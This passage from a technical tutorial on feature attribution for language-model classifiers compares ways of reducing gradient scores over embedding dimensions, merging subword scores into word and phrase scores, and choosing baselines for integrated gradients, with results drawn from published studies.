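The L2 norm of the products also depends on the axes used for the embeddings. The token from earlier has embedding $(2, -1)$ and gradient $(0.3, 0.5)$, so its products are $(0.6, -0.5)$, with a sum of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.78. If we rotate the axes so that the embedding becomes $(2.24, 0)$ and adjust the next layer's weights to match, the network gives the same output for every text, but the products become $(0.1, 0)$. The sum is still 0.1, but the L2 norm drops from 0.78 to 0.1.

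The L2 norm of the plain gradient does not have this problem, because rotation does not change a vector's length. It measures the largest effect that a small change of a given size in the token's embedding can have on the output. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposes calling this quantity "sensitivity" and reserving "saliency" for gradient×input and integrated gradients, which estimate the effect of the word that is present. A model may be very sensitive to changes at a position even if the word there contributed little to the output.

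Such reversals occur in practice. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) includes an example in which a BERT model classified the sentiment of a film-review sentence containing the name "eastwood". The L2 norm of the gradient ranked "eastwood" highest of all tokens, the gradient×input dot product ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients ranked it in the middle. A developer who suspected the model of relying on actors' names could find evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method used.

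### Means against L2 norms

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared the mean with the L2 norm on three kinds of network and three tasks: judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and judging the sentiment of film reviews and of tweets. They trained five copies of each model. One of their tests masked 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scored, and measured the area under the curve of the model's performance. A smaller area means that performance fell sooner, so the top-ranked tokens mattered more. These are the results for BERT:

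| Score | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Gradient×input, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Gradient×input, L2 norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient, "mean" | 38.0 | 49.3 | 39.2 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |

With the mean, gradient×input was about as good as random scores on two tasks and worse on film reviews. With the L2 norm, it was clearly better than random on sentence pairs and tweets. No score in the table clearly beat random on film reviews, where the best one, the gradient's L2 norm, was ahead by only 0.2, far less than the variation between copies of the model. For gradient×input, the L2 norm also agreed better than the mean with the words that human annotators had marked. On sentence pairs, the L2 norm scored 0.624, compared with 0.356 for the mean and 0.297 for random scores, though agreement with people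 is only weak evidence about the model.

Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the mean does badly because averaging so many values smooths out the differences. Dividing by 768 doesn't change the ranking, which leaves cancellation between positive and negative contributions as the explanation, made worse in BERT by its normalisation layers. If so, the result counts equally against the dot product, which is the same sum without the division. For a convolutional network, however, mean gradient×input was a better guide to the model's confidence, which is plausible because signed scores separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

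The two rows for the plain gradient are almost identical, probably because the software returns absolute values. Zaman and Belinkov (2022) report the same near-tie in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* and note that their gradient method does this. The mean of absolute values is the L1 norm divided by $d$, so these rows probably compare two norms.

Zaman and Belinkov tested integrated gradients, which Atanasova and colleagues did not. They fine-tuned two multilingual models on English sentence pairs, scored the words of each English sentence and of its translations into other languages, and matched each word with its counterpart. They argue that a faithful method should give matching words similar scores. The average rank correlation for integrated gradients was 0.19 with the mean and 0.61 with the L2 norm. For gradient×input, it was 0.06 with the mean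 and 0.72 with the L2 norm.

These correlations are weak evidence that the L2 norm finds the words that matter. The L2 norm of a layer's activations uses no gradient and does not depend on the chosen output, yet its correlation was 0.70, higher than that of every version of integrated gradients. A score can evidently be consistent across translations without explaining the prediction.

### Planted shortcuts

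Bastings and colleagues inserted tokens into texts so that they would know which ones mattered. They added new tokens to the vocabulary and put them into copies of texts from three datasets, where these tokens alone determined the label. In the simplest version, one token determined the class. In another, a token determined the class only if a second token was also present. In a third, two tokens appeared together and their order determined the class. The altered copies made each training set 20% larger.

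The models learned the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, they averaged over 99.9% accuracy, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. The planted tokens must therefore have been the ones that mattered. Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of planted tokens among the one or two top-ranked tokens. For short film-review sentences it was:

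| Model and score | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM, gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| LSTM, gradient×input, dot product | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| BERT, gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| BERT, gradient×input, dot product | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

On the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence, the dot product did best, and the L2 norm typically found only one of two planted tokens. On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient was nearly perfect, with a lowest precision of 0.87 across all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. The L1 norm did equally well. Integrated gradients, summed into one score per token, did much worse than either norm even in their best configuration.

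Here the mean is a mean of signed slopes. It fails because adding up the slopes gives the effect of raising every dimension by the same small amount. No change of wording does that, so the sign of the result is arbitrary. The BERT results on a third dataset, toxic comments, fit this explanation. With the mean, a single planted token had an average rank of 48, and a reader had to go down to about rank 70 to find both tokens of a pair. If each planted token lands at the top or the bottom of the list by chance, the expected ranks are half and three quarters of the text's length. That is a ratio of 2 to 3, close to the observed 48 to 70.

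The mean has nevertheless spread through citation. Bastings and colleagues point to a study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues that adopted the mean, citing earlier work, and then found single-token shortcuts in film reviews only 12–13% of the time.

This experiment is good evidence for using the L2 norm of the gradient to check whether a BERT classifier has learned to rely on a few particular words. It is weaker evidence about reductions in general, because Bastings and colleagues compared the norms with the mean only for the plain gradient, and never took an L2 norm of gradient×input or of integrated gradients. The gap between the gradient's L2 norm and integrated gradients therefore reflects differences in both method and reduction. A planted token that decides the label by itself is also an easy case for an unsigned score, because there is little opposing evidence to distinguish from supporting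 evidence.

### Does the sign help?

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, compared the signed sum with its absolute value. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on texts with a random share of tokens masked, so that masked texts would resemble its training data. Then they masked the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, recomputed the scores, masked another 10%, and so on. They measured the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking. A larger area means better scores.

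On film-review sentences, integrated gradients scored 31.8 with the sign and 13.7 without it. Part of this gap arises because with signed scores the test first removes the words that support the label and leaves the words against it, which can make the model give the opposite answer. Madsen and colleagues therefore leave open whether the comparison is fair. But the advantage is real for a user who wants to know which words supported a label, because signed scores rank those words first.

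Gradient×input gave the opposite result, −3.7 with the sign and 7.1 without it. The size of the score helped identify which tokens mattered, but ranking tokens by the signed score was worse than random, so keeping the sign is useful only if the method gets the sign right.

### Current practice

Recent work still uses different reductions. Liu and colleagues use the L2 norm for their own gradient scores and for the gradient×input scores they compare them with. *ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the dot product. Wang and colleagues compute gradient×input for 239 language models on the same 1,200 multiple-choice questions and turn each model's scores into a fingerprint. They use these fingerprints to predict whether two models are related, for instance by fine-tuning, with 86.7% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the best alternative. This shows that the scores differ systematically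 between models, but it does not test whether the high-scoring words mattered for any one answer. The dot product gives a signed sum, which is practical here because Wang and colleagues need to add up the scores of word pieces to compare models that split words differently.

Liu and Wang both call their score gradient×input, but token A could rank first under one score and behind token B under the other. Papers often leave out the details that cause such differences. Madsen and colleagues note that readers often have to check the code to learn whether a score is signed.

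Seldon's *Integrated gradients for text classification on the IMDB dataset*, a film-review example for its alibi software library, adds up the 50 numbers for each word and keeps the sign.

### From scores to colours

Most readers see coloured text rather than numbers, and the colouring can also change how they interpret the scores. Seldon shades words green for positive scores and pink for negative ones. The largest absolute score in each review sets the end of the colour scale, and zero stays in the middle. This preserves the signs and relative sizes of scores within a review, but the colours can't be compared across reviews. A review with scores of 0.02 and 0.01 looks the same as one with scores of 2 and 1, so the colours are vivid even when the model hardly responded to any word.

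Atanasova and colleagues display scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The usual formula subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range. Applied to the signed sums above, it turns C's −0.7 into 0, A's 0.2 into 0.69 and B's 0.6 into 1. C has the largest effect but now looks irrelevant, and a token that scored 0 before rescaling would get 0.54.

Other displays show each token's share of the total. *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (2021) divides each word's L1 norm by the total for the sentence, which in the example gives A 55%, B 18% and C 27%. The signed sums total only 0.1, so dividing by that total would give B a share of 600%. Dividing by the total of their absolute values, 1.5, gives A 13%, B 40% and C −47%. Shares also shrink as a text gets longer, so 5% may be a lot in a long document but very little in a short sentence.

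Clipping, which sets negative scores to zero, removes C from the explanation. The remaining scores add up to 0.8, although the output rose by only 0.1, and the reader sees only the evidence for the prediction.

Hiding weak scores makes a long text easier to read but can conceal most of the attribution. Suppose one word in a 100-word review scores 0.5 and each of the other 99 scores 0.02. A display that shows only the top word omits 1.98 of the 2.48 total, about four fifths, and makes a prediction based on the entire review look as if it were based on one word. Printing the hidden total next to the text would prevent that misreading.

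## Should scores go to subwords, words or phrases?

The reduction leaves one score per token, but many tokens are fragments of words. BERT's tokenizer works through a word from left to right, each time taking the longest matching piece in its vocabulary. *More Than Words* (2021) gives the example of "ailments", which becomes "ai", "##lm" and "##ents", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word.

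If a tokenizer splits "ailments" into "ai" and "lments", a reader can do little with a score on "ai". That piece has nothing to do with illness on its own, and unrelated words that start with the same letters can share its embedding. The score also doesn't correspond to a sensible edit, since no writer would delete "ai" and leave "lments" behind.

Subword scores can still interest researchers who study how a model recognises a word. *DePass* (2025), a method that splits the forward pass into contributions from each token, suggests that a high score on one subword may mark what triggers the model's memory of the full word. For most other purposes, words are the better unit. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), an explanation library, uses words by default because subwords can be hard to interpret.

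### Merging the pieces of a word

Suppose a tokenizer splits "minor untreated ailments" into six tokens, and integrated gradients give them the scores in the first row. The other rows show four ways to combine these into word scores, with the top word in bold.

| | minor | untreated | ailments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of the pieces | 0.4 | −0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 0.4 | −0.2 | **0.6** | 0.8 |
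| Mean | **0.4** | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | **0.4** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Largest absolute value, with its sign | **0.4** | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

As with embedding dimensions, only the sum preserves completeness. Taking the maximum changes the sign of the score for "untreated", turning it from evidence against the output into evidence for it.

Summing subword scores favours words with many pieces. If every token gets a stray 0.1, a three-piece word gets 0.3 and a one-piece word gets 0.1. Averaging can understate words with many pieces. If one piece scores 0.6 and two others score 0, the word's mean is 0.2, although the word accounts for 0.6 of the change in the output. Rare words have the most pieces, so averaging tends to understate names and technical terms.

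For signed scores from integrated gradients, summing the subword scores is the best choice because the sum is the word's share of the change in the output. L2 norms don't satisfy completeness, and summing them raises a word's score with every extra subword, so taking the maximum is a reasonable alternative.

Published work uses all three rules. *More Than Words* averages the pieces' scores. *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum when it compares scores with the words that people marked. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up SHAP scores, which average a token's effect over many combinations of the other tokens. It uses the sum because SHAP scores are also meant to add up to a total.

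### What libraries do by default

Two libraries for explaining language models merge token scores by default in ways that break completeness. Interpreto's *Integrated Gradients* documentation lists the mean as the default and the sum as an option. According to Interpreto's *API* documentation, the library computes token scores first for gradient methods and merges them afterwards, so the choice of word level does not change the gradients.

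*Inseq* (2023), which introduced a toolkit for text-generating models, describes merging as a fundamental but often overlooked step. When a user asks the toolkit to merge subwords, it keeps the score with the largest absolute value, including its sign. Pieces with scores of 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1 therefore become −0.7, although their sum is −0.3. Inseq correctly computes the probability of a generated word by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the pieces' log probabilities, so the attribution scores for a whole generated word should also be summed over its pieces.

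The toolkit finds word boundaries by looking for a symbol that some tokenizers put at the start of a word. If the model's tokenizer uses a different symbol, the toolkit logs a warning and leaves the subwords unmerged.

A word's score can also depend on whether its pieces are merged before or after reducing over embedding dimensions. *Inseq* describes merging first. For example, a word might have two pieces with contributions (0.5, −0.1) and (−0.3, 0.4). Merging first, by keeping the value with the largest magnitude in each dimension, gives (0.5, 0.4), which sums to 0.9. Summing each piece first gives 0.4 and 0.1, and the larger of these is 0.4. The word's actual contribution is 0.5, the sum of all four values. If both steps use sums, the order makes no difference.

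### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Two models may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so their token scores cannot be compared position by position. To compare the 239 models in their fingerprint study, Wang and colleagues spread each token's score evenly over its characters, then add up the character scores in each word, using spaces as word boundaries. If a token lies inside one word, its whole score goes to that word. If it covers parts of two words, its score is divided between them.

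One method splits each token's score evenly among its characters and assigns the score of a space to the word before it. This preserves the total but can credit the wrong word. Many tokenizers attach the space to the start of the next word. If the token's span includes that space, " a" has two characters, and half its score goes to the previous word. With a tokenizer that leaves the space out, "a" would get the full score. Assigning each space to the word after it would avoid this difference for such tokens.

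Merging also doesn't correct for differences in scale between models. One model's logit may change by 10 between baseline and input and another's by 2, so comparing their scores requires ranks, shares or a measure that ignores overall size. Wang and colleagues group models into families using cosine distance, which compares only the pattern of scores.

### Grouping by syntax

Some meanings belong to more than one word. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) applied integrated gradients to BERTAgent, a model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, a focus on setting and achieving goals. BERTAgent's tokenizer splits "unmotivated" into three tokens. The researchers used character positions to match tokens to the words found by spaCy, an open-source language-processing library, and added up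 the scores within each word.

In one paper's example, a sentence containing "are not lazy", most of the score went to "not". To have "not lazy" or "are not lazy" carry the positive meaning instead, the paper used spaCy's dependency parse to find leaf words (words with no dependents) that share a parent, and added their scores together.

Other steps in the same procedure change the totals. They set scores to zero if their sign disagrees with the text's overall rating, hide scores below the average, and rescale the largest score to match the rating. If "are", "not" and "lazy" score 0.05, 0.6 and −0.1, they sum to 0.55, but the phrase gets 0.65 if the −0.1 is set to zero before grouping. Any analysis should use the scores from before these steps.

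Three psychologists judged the resulting displays. Aghababaei and colleagues chose 200 texts with clear agency ratings and dropped 22 because at least one expert thought BERTAgent had the sign wrong. For most of the remaining 178, the experts thought the display had found much or all of the agentic wording, but false alarms occurred in about 20% of texts. Two of the experts agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.63 to 0.66. The third agreed with them much less, at 0.21 to 0.30. These judgments suggest that the displays are plausible readings of the texts, but they are weak evidence about what BERTAgent relied on. They also cannot show that grouping helped, because the experts did not rate ungrouped scores.

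### Why adding scores misses interactions

A small model shows why "not" can take all the credit. Let $n$ be 1 if "not" is present and $l$ be 1 if "lazy" is present, and let

$$F(n, l) = -l + 2nl$$

The model gives "lazy" alone a score of −1, "not" alone 0, and "not lazy" 1. Along the straight line from a baseline of $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the inputs $n$ for "not" and $l$ for "lazy" both equal $\alpha$. The slope for $n$ is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, and the slope for $l$ is $-1 + 2\alpha$, which averages 0. Integrated gradients therefore attribute 1 to "not" and 0 to "lazy", even though the model handles the negation correctly.

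The two scores add up to 1, which is the right total for the phrase. But a cruder model, $F(n, l) = n$, in which "not" is positive wherever it appears, also yields 1 for "not" and 0 for "lazy". So neither the word scores nor their sum shows whether a model combines the two words or ignores "lazy".

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, proposed Integrated Hessians to recover this information. The method applies integrated gradients to the integrated gradients themselves, to measure how much one input affects the score of another. For two different inputs $i$ and $j$,

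$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 F\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

In the negation model, the second derivative is 2 and the integral of $\alpha\beta$ is ¼, so the interaction between "not" and "lazy" is ½ in each order, or 1 in total. In the cruder model, the interaction is 0.

Each word's ordinary score equals its own term $\Gamma_{ii}$ plus its interactions with every other word. The summed score of a phrase therefore includes part of the phrase's interactions with words outside it. A word's $\Gamma_{ii}$ also isn't the effect of that word alone. In the negation model, $\Gamma_{ii}$ is ½ for "not" and −½ for "lazy", although "not" alone leaves the output at 0.

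Janizek and colleagues compared two sentiment models on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence and had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". The interactions fit the predictions, but this is only one illustrative sentence.

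For a single pair of words, it is simpler to run the model four times, with both words, with each word alone, and with neither. The interaction is the output with both words, minus the output with each word alone, plus the output with neither. In the negation model this gives $1 - 0 - (-1) + 0 = 2$, and in the cruder model $1 - 1 - 0 + 0 = 0$. On real text, the altered sentences may be out of distribution, so the result depends on how the user removes a word.

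Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested interaction methods on small networks that had learned artificial languages with 100% accuracy. The networks had to rely on the languages' grammar rules, so the correct interactions between symbols were known. The methods varied widely in how well they found these interactions, and good results on the artificial languages did not reliably carry over to a language model judging English sentences. An important interaction is therefore worth checking by editing the text.

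### Integrated Directional Gradients

Sikdar and colleagues (2021) designed Integrated Directional Gradients to score groups of words directly. The groups are the phrases in a sentence's parse tree, which divides the sentence into nested parts: single words, then phrases such as "not lazy", then the whole sentence. For each group $S$, the method averages the slope in one direction along the usual straight path:

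$$\mathrm{IDG}(S) = \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\cdot u_S\,d\alpha$$

Here $\nabla F$ is the gradient for the whole sentence. The direction $u_S$ has length 1 and points from the baseline to the input for the words in $S$, with zeros for all other words. The method then takes absolute values and divides them by their total over all the groups in the tree. A group's final score is the sum of these values for the group itself and every smaller group inside it. The whole sentence therefore scores 1, and a phrase scores at least as much as its parts combined.

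Sikdar and colleagues applied the method to two text classifiers on three sentiment datasets and reported that it captured negations and conjunctions. That finding calls for caution, because Integrated Directional Gradients cannot distinguish the small model above that handles the negation from the one that ignores "lazy". The integral is the sum of the group's ordinary integrated gradients, divided by the length of the group's difference from the baseline. In both models, this gives 1 for "not", 0 for "lazy" and about 0.71 for the pair. After normalisation, the final scores are 0.59, 0 and 1.

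A phrase can score high even if its words do not interact, and taking absolute values removes the direction of the effect. Jumelet and Zuidema mentioned the method but did not test it.

### Sentences and whole examples

In a long prompt, even words may be too small a unit. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that adds up gradient scores over words, sentences or paragraphs. In one scenario, a developer asks a model to recommend dishes and includes worked examples in the prompt, but the model recommends a quiche to someone who can't eat eggs. Sentence scores point to a line in one example, and next to it the developer finds a mistaken recommendation of onion soup for someone who dislikes onions.

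Tenney and colleagues warn that summing over many tokens can make long segments look more important than they are, though this caused no major trouble in their own case studies. A 30-token sentence scoring 0.02 per token would total 0.6 and rank above a three-token instruction scoring 0.15 per token, which would total 0.45. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead averages the scores between every token in one sentence and every token in another. Averaging would rank the instruction first. Showing the total and the number of tokens lets the reader work out the mean as well.

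The choice between summing scores and taking their maximum doesn't always matter. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) scored whole worked examples in a prompt and found the same overall trend with sums and maxima for every attribution method.

### Attributing generated sentences without gradients

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) scores sentences directly, so there are no token scores to merge. The method is for models whose weights are not public, which makes gradients unavailable. It turns each sentence of the prompt and the response into a vector, then trains a separate network to distinguish real prompt–response pairs from mismatched ones. This network gives each pair an "energy", which is low if the prompt and response fit together.

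A second network learns to select the prompt sentences behind a chosen sentence of the response. Its training rewards selections that fit the response sentence well and leave out prompt sentences that fit it badly, and penalises selecting too many. Once trained, it produces each explanation in one pass, without calling the original model.

Rezaee and colleagues tested the method on three instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B, using open-ended conversations and factual biographies. They describe its attribution quality as competitive with other methods. Its main weakness is that a sentence can fit the answer perfectly without influencing it, as when the prompt states a fact that the model had already learned and would have given anyway. Rezaee and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are observational, so a user still has to delete the sentence and rerun the model to find out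 whether it affected the answer.

They call sentences "concepts", but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses that word for an idea that a domain expert could recognise in a text. Each concept has a label, a short description and a set of characteristic words. Scores for these concepts show which topics influenced an output. A high score for "medical advice" would not show which sentence of the prompt introduced the topic, so someone who wants to edit the prompt also needs scores for its words or sentences.

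## Which baseline should stand for a missing word?

Integrated gradients scores each subword, word or sentence against a baseline $x'$. By completeness, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so changing the baseline changes what they explain.

Suppose a sentiment model gives a review a logit of 3.0 for "positive". It gives 0.5 for a row of zero vectors, 2.0 for a row of padding tokens and 3.4 for a more enthusiastic review. With these three inputs as baselines, the first review's word scores add up to 2.5, 1.0 and −0.4. The choice of baseline also changes what the scores explain. Scores from the zero baseline explain why the logit is 3.0 and not 0.5, while scores from the enthusiastic review explain why the first review came out slightly less positive than that one.

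For two baselines $a$ and $b$ of the same length, the totals differ by $F(b) - F(a)$, whatever the text. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured how large such outputs can be when a baseline consists only of mask tokens or only of padding:

| Number of tokens in the baseline | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
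| Output for padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

At length 100, switching from mask to padding takes 1.05 off the total of the scores for every text.

Switching the baseline token can also reverse the sign of a word's score. If a model adds up one number per word, a word's integrated-gradients score is its number minus the baseline token's. A word whose number is 0.3 then scores 0.3 against a mask token at 0, but −0.2 against a padding token at 0.5.

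### Features that equal the baseline

Integrated gradients multiply the average slope by the difference $x_{ik} - x'_{ik}$, so a feature that equals its baseline value scores zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article about image classifiers, shows the danger using the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. If the baseline is 0, a patient's blood sugar of 0 gets no importance, even though that level would be fatal. Similarly, if the baseline is a black image, black pixels score zero even when they make up the object in the picture.

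A word's embedding rarely equals the baseline exactly, but it may lie close to it. The absolute value of a token's summed score is at most the embedding's distance from the baseline times the largest gradient norm along the path. A word near the baseline therefore tends to get a small score, regardless of its role in the text.

### Zero vectors

The best argument for a baseline of zeros is that it removes what the token supplies. In BERT, which adds a position vector to each word's embedding, only the position information remains. In Llama, normalising a zero vector gives a zero vector, so the first attention layer takes no content from that position. A zero vector can also be used in any model, whatever special tokens it has.

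Attention layers still give some weight to a position with a zero vector, which dilutes the contributions of other positions. Zero vectors are also out of distribution, and Liu and colleagues found that gradients near them can be badly distorted.

### Padding tokens

Padding fills unused space in the input, and software normally tells the model to ignore it. When padding replaces the words of a text as a baseline, the model has to process vectors that it usually skips.

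Researchers disagree about what is wrong with the padding embedding. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that training leaves it untouched, so it could lie very close to some words and far from others. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest that training may have changed it, which would explain why padding produces outputs well above zero. The two explanations can't both hold for the same embedding. Anyone using a padding baseline can measure the distance from the padding embedding to the nearest words in the vocabulary with one pass through the embedding table.

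### Mask tokens

Masked language models are trained with a mask token that hides words. Enguehard argues that this token's embedding should ideally be equally close to every word, because it has to stand in for all of them. This is a better reason than any for using the padding token, although it rests on how training should shape the embedding rather than on a measurement.

The mask token also has a meaning of its own, because training teaches the model to infer the hidden word from its neighbours. In "The film was [mask] and I loved every minute", the model can guess that the missing word is positive, so masking "wonderful" may barely change the output. That small change would be the true effect of masking, but a poor measure of how much the model used "wonderful" when it was there.

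At the baseline, every word is masked, so the model has no context for inferring the missing words. BERT's pretraining hides only about 15% of the tokens, so a fully masked sentence is out of distribution. Ordinary fine-tuning makes this worse because the classifier learns from complete sentences. Madsen and colleagues' fine-tuning on randomly masked texts, described earlier, addresses both problems.

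### The mean embedding

The mean of all the embeddings in the vocabulary favours no particular word, but there may be no word at that point. Suppose embeddings have one dimension, half the words are at −1 and half at 1, and the model computes $F(x) = x^2$. The output is 1 for every word, but at the mean embedding, 0, the output is 0. Integrated gradients from the mean therefore give every word a score of 1, even though replacing one word with another never changes the output.

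The average also counts each vocabulary entry once, so a rare fragment has as much influence as "the". Weighting each embedding by how often its token occurs would fix that, but the result still wouldn't be the embedding of an actual word.

### Averaging over many baselines

The user can also compute scores from many baselines and average the scores instead of the embeddings. In the example above, a baseline of −1 and a baseline of 1 both give a word the correct score of 0. For a linear model, averaging the scores gives the same result as using the mean embedding. Transformers are not linear, so the two results can differ.

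*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes an efficient version called expected gradients, which draws a new baseline $x'^{(j)}$ and a random point $\alpha_j$ between 0 and 1 at each of $m$ steps:

$$\mathrm{EG}_{ik}(x) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(x_{ik} - x'^{(j)}_{ik}\big)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'^{(j)} + \alpha_j(x - x'^{(j)})\big)}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

With enough steps, the scores add up to $F(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines. Averaging also solves the blood-sugar problem, since a feature that equals one baseline will differ from most of the others. However, it converges more slowly, so with the same number of steps, the scores add up less accurately than those from ordinary integrated gradients.

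The user still has to decide where the baselines come from. For images, the article discusses uniform random pixels, Gaussian noise around the real image and other images from the training data. Embeddings have no fixed range to draw from, as pixels do, so the closest equivalent of uniform pixels is a random token at each position, which gives real embeddings in a meaningless order. Training texts of the same length are more realistic, and attributions computed against them explain why the model's output for this text differs from its output for a typical text. Noise around the input's own embeddings is less useful, because a slightly disturbed copy of a word's embedding still carries most of the word's information.

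### A matched prompt

A second real text can also serve as the baseline. A researcher who wants to know why a model gives "she" a high logit after "My sister is a nurse and" might use "My brother is a pilot and" as the baseline. If both prompts have the same number of tokens, their positions line up. "My", "is", "a" and "and" score zero because they don't change, and the scores of "sister" and "nurse" add up to the difference between the two logits.

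The advantage is that both ends of the path are ordinary text. Swapping the two prompts only reverses the sign of every score, so it doesn't matter which one is the baseline. The drawback is that the scores only divide up the difference in the model's output between these two prompts, so shared words get zero even if the model used them.

If the prompts differ in a single token, that token's score equals the whole change in the output, by completeness. Running the model once on each prompt gives the same number without gradients, so a matched baseline is worth the computation only when several tokens differ.

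### Which tokens stay the same

Most baselines replace only the words. Aghababaei and colleagues kept the embeddings of RoBERTa's start marker, end marker and padding in all their baselines, so that these tokens scored zero. If the baseline replaced the markers too, the total attribution would include the effect of breaking the format the model was trained on. For a chat model, the same reasoning applies to the markers that separate the system prompt, the user's message and the reply.

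As in the earlier BERT example, these zeros don't show whether the model used the markers. The same is true of any text held constant, so a user who wants to know how much a system prompt contributed has to replace its words in the baseline and keep only its markers.

The baseline also keeps the text's length and the position of every token, so no word receives credit for the effect of length. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured outputs that fell from 1.36 to 0.07 as the number of mask tokens grew from 1 to 100, so length alone can change the output by more than 1.

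### Should the baseline's output be zero?

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline at which the model's output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output. Sinha Roy and Kundu chose the mask token partly for this reason, and their measurements support it over padding at lengths of 25 and above. For a single token, both baselines fail about equally.

Whether an output of zero is neutral depends on the target. Zero is neutral for a rating that runs from negative to positive, and for the difference between two classes' logits, where it means the model is undecided between them. A two-class probability is neutral at 0.5. A single logit has no neutral value, because adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. When zero is neutral, a baseline output near zero makes the total easier to read but doesn't show that the baseline is uninformative.

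Aghababaei and colleagues also chose a baseline partly by this criterion, but their results suggest that it is a poor guide to which baseline best identifies the words that matter. They compared zero, mask, padding and mean baselines on BERTAgent, which rates text on a scale where 0 is neutral. The zero baseline had the output closest to 0 at almost every text length. The output for the padding and mean baselines peaked for very short texts and settled at a high value for long ones. Yet the zero, padding and mean baselines performed about equally well when the researchers tested them by removing the highest-scoring words.

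### From padding to mask

The strongest evidence for the mask token comes from Enguehard, who ran the same methods with padding and mask baselines on three models and three film-review datasets. The measures included comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted class's probability after erasing the top 20% of tokens (higher is better), and log-odds, a related measure on a logarithmic scale (more negative is better). The results below are for SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences. Each cell gives the padding result first, then the mask result.

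| Model | Integrated gradients, comprehensiveness | Gradient×input, comprehensiveness | Integrated gradients, log-odds | Gradient×input, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.251 → 0.445 | 0.112 → 0.112 | −0.954 → −1.96 | −0.402 → −0.412 |
| RoBERTa | 0.227 → 0.405 | 0.085 → 0.076 | −0.726 → −1.44 | −0.318 → −0.199 |
| BERT | 0.235 → 0.345 | 0.092 → 0.092 | −0.658 → −0.981 | −0.454 → −0.263 |

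Integrated gradients improved on both measures in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Its largest gain in comprehensiveness was from 0.186 to 0.534, for DistilBERT on full-length reviews. DeepLIFT, which also needs a baseline, improved too, from 0.053 to 0.170 for DistilBERT on SST-2.

The gradient×input columns work as a control because gradient×input uses no baseline. Its scores should be identical in both experiments, so any difference in its results must come from the test. On BERT, its log-odds changed from −0.454 to −0.263, which suggests that the token used for erasing changed along with the baseline. Its comprehensiveness stayed at 0.092.

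On Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film-review sentences, the contrast is even clearer. Gradient×input had the same comprehensiveness in both experiments for all three models, to the precision reported, while its log-odds on BERT went from −0.806 to −0.438. Most likely, the two experiments used different tokens only for the log-odds test. RoBERTa on SST-2 is an exception because its comprehensiveness also changed, though only by 0.009.

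The documentation for time_interpret, Enguehard's software library, is compatible with this explanation. The library's comprehensiveness and log-odds functions each take their own replacement value, which defaults to zero and is separate from the baseline used to compute the scores. A script could therefore change the replacement in one test and not in the other. The documentation doesn't show which values produced the published results.

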